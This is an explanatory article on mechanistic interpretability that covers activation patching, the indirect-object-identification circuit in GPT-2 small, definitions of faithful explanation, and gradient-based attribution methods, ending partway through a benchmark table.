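# Faithfulness and Sufficiency of Explanations That Cite a Model's Internal Features

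## How a model's output is explained by what happens inside it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the network that produce it. The explanation is usually a short list of parts, out of thousands or millions, that were enough to produce the output. It may rank the parts, with a number for each one's contribution, or show in a diagram which parts feed into which. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

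### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the text then has a running vector, which is updated as it passes through the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, which does no processing itself, and adds its result back in, so what a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some part of the network cancels it.

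A layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads run in parallel, and each moves information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector from the stream at the current position, and a "key" vector from the stream at the current position and at each earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position, or the more it "attends" there. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the current position. Where a head attends and what it moves are separate, so an explanation has to account for both.

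The second stage is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries between the two multiplications are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

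If h is the stream before a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The final residual stream is the sum of the vectors for the input tokens and everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks have added, so it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed. A last matrix turns this stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

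Much of the evidence about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards.

### Activations, units, features and circuits

An activation is the number or vector that a part of the network produces while processing an input. Activations change from one input to the next, even though the network uses the same weights each time.

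To explain a model's output, a researcher must first decide what to treat as a unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) compares the candidates. A neuron is a single entry of an activation vector. An attention head is a larger unit, and its activation is the whole vector it adds to the residual stream. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, and its activation is the strength of that combination in a given vector. A learned feature is a direction that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, finds after training on the first network's activations. Researchers can go through neurons and heads one by one because they are built into the model, but there is no such list of directions, so finding the useful ones requires an additional tool with its own assumptions.

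A feature is a property that the activations encode and that later computation may use, for instance that a name has already occurred in the sentence. (An "input feature" is a part of the input itself, such as the second occurrence of the name.) Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of the concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Sometimes a feature and a unit coincide, though nothing in the architecture guarantees this. For example, a neuron might be active only at the word "blue" and push the output towards blue things when someone increases its activation.

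A circuit is a subset of a model's units and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents the whole model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one enters the input of the other. Because all nodes communicate through the shared residual stream, even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that still connects the input to the logits. It can describe the computation on a single prompt or on a task, averaged over many prompts.

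### Mary, John and the logit difference

The standard example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. In each sentence, the subject's name occurs twice and the indirect object's name once.

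The measure of success was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the other tokens in the vocabulary also receive some probability.

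The logit difference has advantages over the probability. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that if a unit raises the logits of both names equally, because some name should come next, its effect cancels out in the subtraction. This leaves only effects on the choice between Mary and John. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a head's contribution to it is about the same whatever the other heads are doing. By contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also goes up when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

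### Changing an activation to see what depends on it

Suppose an attention head is active whenever a name is repeated. Observing this does not show whether the output depends on the head. To find out, researchers replace the head's activation, run the rest of the network, and measure the effect on the output. Replacing an activation to remove the information in it is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

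Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, because later layers may depend on the activation's average value, which can be far from zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the result depends on which set is used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that one of the names is repeated. They also took a separate average for each template to preserve grammatical information.

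Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on one other input, such as a sentence with three names. The replacement is therefore at least a value that the model produces on some real text. A circuit's score can depend heavily on which kind of ablation the researcher uses.

Activation patching makes the comparison between two inputs explicit. For IOI it goes as follows:

1. Choose a clean prompt, here the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable.
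2. Run the model on one of the two prompts and save its activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite the activation of one chosen unit with the saved one. All later parts of the network compute with the new value.
4. Compare the logit difference with what it was without the patch.
5. Repeat for every unit of interest.

Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one shows which units break the behaviour when they change. This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement. Copying in the other direction shows which units restore the behaviour, and these are often different units.

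Either way, patching detects only units that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" reveals units that detect repetition. If the roles are swapped instead, so that Mary does the giving, patching finds units that track the recipient. A unit that registers only that a name should come next has the same activation in every version, so these experiments will miss it even if the model's output depends heavily on it.

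Wang and colleagues also introduced a finer variant, path patching. It sends the changed activation only to chosen receivers and keeps the other heads at their original values, which separates a head's direct influence on the output from its influence through other heads.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first looking for heads that directly raise "Mary" over "John". Three heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, did this most strongly. At the last position, these heads give on average 0.59 of their attention to "Mary", and they appear to copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers passed names through each head's value and output matrices alone. The input name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

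To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries, which led them to four heads in the layers just before. When they replaced what these heads contribute, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. These heads attend mostly to the second "John", where even earlier heads have left a signal that the name is repeated.

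The S-inhibition heads evidently pass on the position of the repeated name more than its identity. In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence in which "Mary" and the first "John" had swapped places, which moved the first occurrence of the repeated name without changing the name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". When the researchers kept the positions and changed the names at random, it fell only to 2.45.

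The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and give a similar signal |
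| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last token | Take over after an ablation of the name movers |

In plain terms, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

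This explanation combines a causal claim with an interpretation. The causal claim is that the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour. When every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the logit difference stays within 0.46 of its original 3.56, so 87% of the behaviour remains. The interpretation is that each class of heads does the job its name describes. The evidence for this comes from attention patterns and tests such as the copying test, and it is uneven. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers closely, but they list several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they didn't have time to make.

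Both claims are narrower than the diagram suggests. They describe an average over sentences from 15 templates, not any particular sentence, and they cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, and when they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The claim is therefore that the 26 heads are enough as long as the MLP blocks keep running.

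An average can also hide large differences between cases. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes of GPT-2 small, which picks the wrong name in slightly under 1% of IOI sentences. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Wang and colleagues' account is therefore a poor explanation of why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at this task, though it explains fairly well how the model succeeds.

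### Three questions about such an account

The 87% score does not establish whether the account is true of the model. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, and it preserved the logit difference about as well. At most one of the two circuits can be the full list of heads that the model uses, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

It is also unclear how an account like this compares with more general ones. The three-step description mentions no heads, and it covers sentences that none of the templates produce. It also suggests where the model should make errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a remark that mentioned Mary a second time, so that no name occurred only once, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time. The list of heads may be less specific to the task than one would think. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much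 Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in several newer models. With one of their two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit did.

A model's output is harder to explain when no unit stands for one thing. In GPT-2 small, the researchers were lucky that a name mover's function can be described in a sentence. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined the same task in Google's newer Gemma-3-4B and found no head so decisive. Patching the strongest head recovered only 0.27 of the change in the logit difference, and three of the top ten did not copy names at all, by the paper's measure. Single neurons are often even harder to interpret, because many respond to several concepts that have no apparent connection. One hypothesis is that models encode far more features than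 their activations have dimensions. If so, a list of neurons or heads may be accurate without showing which features the model used.

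## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of a model's output is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation the model carried out. Researchers still use the definition from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which says that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They had many kinds of explanation in mind, including highlighted input words and written justifications, but the definition fits a circuit just as well. "Reasoning process" need only mean the steps from the input to the output.

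### Convincing, useful and faithful explanations

Faithfulness is separate from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with a second component that writes explanations for its decisions. Developers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in the training ties its explanations to what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was right.

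The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she believes shows how the model reached it. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

They also advise against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with a person's reasons for the right answer does not help either, because the model's mistakes need explaining too. When GPT-2 small wrongly picks "John" instead of "Mary", the reasons "Mary" is right do not explain why the model picked "John".

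An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that marks the input words on which a decision supposedly depended. It marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of explanation more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Their performance improves even though every explanation is random. Any tendency for explanations to look more plausible when the model is right would have some of this effect.

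### Three grades of match

An explanation can match a model at different depths. It may give the same outputs on the tested inputs. It may also respond as the model does to changes in corresponding parts of both, or go through the same intermediate steps.

The 87% for the circuit in GPT-2 small is a recovery score, the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own. Many papers call this number "faithfulness", but it is based only on outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's.

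Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is unsafe because different algorithms can achieve the same effect, as Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The many ways of sorting a list are a standard example.

Multiplication is another. Suppose a program computes 23 × 14 by repeated addition: it starts from 0 and adds 23 fourteen times. The running total is 92 after four additions, 230 after ten, and 322 at the end. Now suppose someone explains the program as long multiplication, which computes 4 × 23 = 92 and 10 × 23 = 230 and adds the two. Here is what happens in each procedure when a tester overwrites these partial results:

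| Test | Repeated addition | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with no change | 322 | 322 |
| Answer after setting the 92 to 0 | 230 | 230 |
| Answer after setting the 230 to 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Answer after setting both to 0 | 92 | 0 |
| What the 230 becomes after setting the 92 to 0 | 138 | 230 |

The explanation predicts the output correctly for these numbers and all others. It also passes when the tester changes one partial result at a time. It fails when the tester changes both, because in repeated addition the second change overwrites the effect of the first. Inspecting the steps also reveals the mismatch, since each running total builds on the one before, whereas the two products in long multiplication are independent of each other. How much a match under interventions shows therefore depends on the range of interventions tried.

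Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the deepest match for a neural network in terms of the activations at each layer. For each layer i, the explanation E gives an activation sᵢ, and the model M produces an activation xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M over a data distribution D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ for inputs from D. Matching values alone would not be enough, since both ways of multiplying produce 92 and 230. They also require the explanation to have the same causal structure as the model at each stage. They say that how close the match must be depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

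### Information that is present but not used

To find out what a layer contains, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the layer's activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. A linear probe can predict words' parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, and people often conclude from this that BERT represents parts of speech and computes with them.

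Two studies count against this. Hewitt and Liang showed that similar probes can also learn randomly assigned labels, so some of the accuracy may come from memorisation by the probe. Elazar and colleagues removed the information the probes relied on, which had very little effect on BERT's language modelling, according to Joshi and colleagues. Elazar and colleagues also found that how easily a probe can extract a property does not correlate with how important the property is for the task. An explanation that cited parts of speech might therefore get an intermediate value right and still be wrong about the computation.

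Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property:

1. The activations carry information about the property, so that a probe can succeed.
2. The model uses this information, so that removing it harms performance.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property. If someone patches in activations from an input that has it, the model becomes more likely to treat another input as though it had it too.

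The part-of-speech information clearly meets only the first of Joshi and colleagues' conditions. The position signal in GPT-2 small does better, because patching in a different position made the model favour the wrong name.

### The complete trace

At the other extreme, one could explain an output by listing every operation the network performed on the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. It exists for every network, and no explanation could be more faithful, since it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. But for the sentence about Mary and John, it would list over a billion multiplications in GPT-2 small, and a reader who checked them all would still not know why the model prefers "Mary".

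A good explanation therefore also has to be short in a way that helps us understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, arguing that we understand data when we can reproduce or predict it from something shorter that uses its regularities. They add that compression is not sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect it to deviate from what the model does on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. The circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates why, since it matches the model's successes far better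 than its errors.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on proxies with different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Every activation can be inspected, but it is hard to establish which shorter description of the activations is the right one.

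### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. To compare claims with evidence, they use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next rung up. Their running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

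For the associational rung, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and check whether the activations h at some layer help to predict this:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

If a model's refusals can be predicted from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal.

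For the interventional rung, researchers set the activations to a chosen value h̃, as in ablation and activation patching. Pearl writes this as do(h := h̃), to distinguish a value that someone has set from one that they have merely observed. The question is whether

p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y).

Such a difference justifies the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might have the same effect. It also does not show that the result carries over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

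A question on the counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer supports a claim about only that run of the model. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which specifies how the variables involved depend on one another.

It is debatable how far this last rung goes beyond ordinary patching. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual must specify what else is held fixed when an activation changes, and that patching does not specify this. However, a network is a deterministic function, so researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the output. Joshi and colleagues also say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

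In one study, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 examined 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals to estimate how often claims go beyond their evidence. For 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording suggested a higher level of evidence than the method provides, usually by one level. Typically, researchers had found by patching that some components affect a behaviour, then wrote of "the circuit" as if there could be only one.

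This figure depends on how one reads common expressions. Joshi and colleagues counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information. When they excluded gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. Seven language models that rated the same claims agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for the size of the gap, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The audit measures how claims are worded, not whether the findings are true. For example, several groups have replicated the results of one paper whose wording went beyond its method.

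### Whether an explanation must name something real

If changing a "deception feature" reliably makes a model more or less deceptive, the feature may be something the model really represents, or it may be a useful fiction. Joshi and colleagues distinguish ontological faithfulness, where an explanation describes what is really there, from instrumental adequacy, where it serves a purpose such as prediction or control. They think researchers often implicitly claim ontological faithfulness while demonstrating only instrumental adequacy.

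Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists, in that they require the entities in a mechanistic explanation to be real. They defend this with an argument from the philosophy of science that if our best theories were far from the truth, their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. They first apply the argument to neural networks, reasoning that because networks do well on data they weren't trained on, their representations probably correspond to structure in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at layer after layer, and these activations meet the conditions for representing something, then the explanation probably describes the network's own algorithm.

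The second step is weaker. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some existing explanations do less well layer by layer. Success is also poor evidence for an explanation if incompatible explanations succeed equally well. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and minimality.

Pragmatists judge explanations by what people can do with them. Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025) to measure progress by results on tasks where success would bring some ultimate goal closer. This avoids relying on internal metrics that reveal little about what the model has learned. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail later. They cite edits that stop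 working when the prompt is paraphrased and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

Their own position is in between. They hold that evidence can at best narrow the options to a class of explanations that researchers cannot tell apart with the available experiments, and that researchers should claim only what all of those explanations have in common.

Whether an explanation lets researchers intervene reliably is an imperfect test of whether it is true. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention's success depends on more than how accurately researchers have located the computation. When one part of a model is ablated, other parts may take over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, so an intervention can fail even when the explanation behind it is right.

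Instrumental adequacy may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model on familiar prompts. If the intervention must also work in unfamiliar conditions, they need a reason to expect that it will. If the explanation describes something the model really uses, that is a good reason, though not a guarantee.

### Whether unfaithfulness matters if the predictions are right

The faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders is also disputed. These networks imitate a model's MLP blocks using a few learned features at a time, each of which can contribute to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a transcoder that matches a toy model's behaviour but replaces its multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

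Some researchers care about this sort of unfaithfulness only when it causes wrong predictions on new kinds of input. They would test the transcoder on inputs unlike its training data, and if it still matched the model, they would not worry about the missing steps. Others think a faithful explanation must also describe the same computation the model performs. Repeated addition and long multiplication, for example, give the same answer for any two whole numbers but are different computations.

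The opposite mismatch between prediction and faithfulness can also occur. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify all of them correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting. Strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, reveal which rule a model has learned.

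The researchers used only strings of the familiar kinds to look for attention heads that track where closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones so far. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers then removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models with one type of tracking head, accuracy on the new strings fell, as expected if these heads help implement the rule. In models with another type, accuracy rose, so the attention patterns of these heads had interfered with the rule, even though the heads' presence predicted that a model would apply it.

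Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour on unseen data is a worthwhile goal whether or not the interpretation is causally faithful. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, where they knew the possible rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models. Doing the same for a single large language model would be much harder.

Testing faithfulness only on familiar inputs can make important attention patterns seem unimportant. In this experiment, removing the patterns lowered accuracy on the familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had substantial effects on the new ones.

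An unfaithful explanation that always predicts a model's output correctly is good enough for someone who only wants to know the output. It is inadequate for questions about the steps themselves, such as whether the model works out an answer or recalls it, and it can mislead someone who wants to repair or modify the model. For example, if the stored value of 4 × 3 were wrong, long multiplication would give the wrong answer for 23 × 14, but repeated addition would still give the right one because it never looks up a product.

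## Attribution scores and what they claim

Many explanations give each unit an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Whether a list of scores is faithful depends on what the numbers mean. In a weighted sum such as y = 3a + 2b, the meaning is clear because a contributes three times its difference from a chosen baseline, whatever the value of b. But a language model also multiplies activations together, rescales them and passes them through non-linear functions. One unit's effect then depends on the others, and there are several ways to divide up the output among the units.

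Suppose y = min(1, a + b), where units a and b both have activation 1 and baseline 0. Ablating either unit alone leaves y at 1, because min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. Ablating both lowers y to 0. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy in its backup name mover heads.

### Gradients as a substitute for patching

Activation patching measures a unit's effect directly. Let z be the unit's activation on the clean prompt, z′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and m the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. The effect is

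m(z) − m(z′).

Each unit or edge needs its own run, which is slow even for GPT-2 small and slower still for larger models.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the slope of m with respect to each activation:

score = (z − z′) · ∂m/∂z.

This would be exact if m were linear between z and z′. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections between units. For an edge from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the slope of m with respect to v's input.

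In the example, a + b = 2 is well past the limit of 1, so a small change in either unit has no effect on the output. Both slopes, and therefore both scores, are 0. Ablating either unit alone also leaves the output unchanged, but this agreement is a coincidence. With a = 2 and b = 0, the slopes are still 0, even though ablating a changes the output from 1 to 0.

Large errors are common in real models too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five units with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from non-linearity in the network after the unit, not in the unit itself. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect on the IOI task but 27th by its attribution patching score.

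Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes. This moved the head up to 12th. The extra term would not help with min(1, a + b), because the function is flat around the starting point, so its second derivatives there are also 0.

### Integrated gradients and the sum rule

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope over the whole path from the baseline to the actual values:

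score of a = (a − a′) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂a dα,

where a′ is the baseline and the slope is the one at a fraction α of the way along a straight line. In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Each slope is 1 for the first half of the path, until a + b reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so each unit scores 1/2.

These scores obey a rule called completeness, which requires them to sum to the change in output:

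sum of all scores = m(actual values) − m(baseline).

Here, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while the gradient scores sum to 0. The rule makes sense only for a set of units that together carry all the information forward, such as the entries of the residual stream after one layer. Adding scores from successive layers would count the same influence more than once.

IG was designed for a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to internal units in different ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare three versions and point out that they need not keep IG's guarantees. The best known is EAP-IG, by Hanna and colleagues. It blends the input vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in n steps, and gives the edge from u to v the score

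(z_u − z′_u) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂m/∂(input of v at step k).

They used n = 5. This version can break the sum rule when activations change at an uneven rate along the path. Suppose a and b both equal x² as the input x goes from 0 to 1. The slopes are 1 until x reaches about 0.71, so with many steps each unit scores 0.71, and the total is 1.41 instead of 1. Conductance, an older version, avoids this by multiplying each step's slope by that step's change in activation before adding the results.

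The third version changes the internal activations directly, one layer at a time. If a and b are in the same layer, each scores 1/2 as before. If they are in different layers, each stays at 1 while the other changes, so the slope is 0 throughout and both score 0. A unit's score can therefore depend on which other units change with it.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

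score = (z − z′) · ρ.

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. In a transformer, this amounts to taking the gradient with three quantities fixed at their values on the clean prompt: the attention weights, the scale factor in each normalisation step, and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input. The same approach works for min(1, a + b), which turns an input of 2 into an output of 1, a ratio of 1/2. Holding this ratio fixed gives y = ½(a + b), so each unit scores 1/2.

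Products need another rule because plain gradients count them twice, and many newer models have MLP blocks that multiply two quantities. For y = ab at a = b = 1, each slope is 1, so the scores sum to 2 even though y is 1. RelP halves the scores, and Arora and colleagues prove that this "half rule" makes them sum correctly when the baseline is 0. If the baseline comes from another prompt, the sum can be wrong, because the fixed quantities would have had different values on that prompt.

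On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did across eight models. The gap was widest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where RelP's scores correlated with the true effects at 0.956 and attribution patching's at 0.006. However, RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so a unit gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is largely how the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work.

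| Method | What the score estimates | Cost per pair of prompts | Score of a and of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Nothing: it measures the effect of replacing one unit | One run per unit | 0 |
| Attribution patching, EAP | That effect, if the slope stayed constant | Two forward passes, one backward | 0 |
| IG, EAP-IG | A share of the total change, from the average slope | About n times the gradient computation | 1/2 |
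| RelP | The effect in a simplified model with some quantities fixed | Two forward passes, one backward | 1/2 |

### Why a score is not a test of need or sufficiency

In the example, a has a score of 1/2, but removing a leaves the output unchanged, and a alone produces the full output. The score therefore doesn't show how much the output would fall without a, or how much of it a would produce alone. Both units have a gradient score of 0, which is no more informative, since removing both eliminates the output.

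The product ab makes the problem clearer:

| At a = b = 1, with baseline 0 | min(1, a + b) | ab |
|---|---|---|
| IG score of each unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after ablating one unit | 1 | 0 |
| Output after ablating both | 0 | 0 |

In the first function, either unit is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the second, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. IG scores are the same in both cases, and so are Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over every order in which the units could be added.

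More accurate estimates of single-unit effects do not solve this. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured a sample of neurons exactly and used the typical error to correct the other scores. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements of the top-scoring neurons. But they note that a circuit built from accurately scored units may still be unfaithful. In the example, each unit's exact effect is 0, so a circuit that kept only units with an effect would drop both and output 0.

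Patching one site at a time misses some interactions. For simplified connections between two sites in a network, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically that the missed interactions depend on the operation connecting the sites, such as a softmax or a normalisation step.

### How well scores pick out circuits

Researchers used to judge a scoring method by how many units its circuits shared with circuits already known from interventions. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues showed that this overlap can be misleading. In GPT-2 small, the circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG both shared most of their nodes with the known circuits, but EAP-IG's circuits often reproduced the model's behaviour much better.

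They compared the two methods on six tasks. When the model had to name the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's recovery score was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads in these circuits had no incoming edges, and EAP had scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block too low. A circuit can therefore contain the right heads but lack the connections that feed them. On IOI, both methods' recovery scores levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

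The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes such comparisons across several models and tasks. It computes the recovery score for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and plots it against size. The circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. A second measure, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that perform the task well, including those that outperform the full model because they leave out units that hurt performance.

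Arora and colleagues added RelP to the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the circuit-model distances, where ARC is a set of school science questions:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
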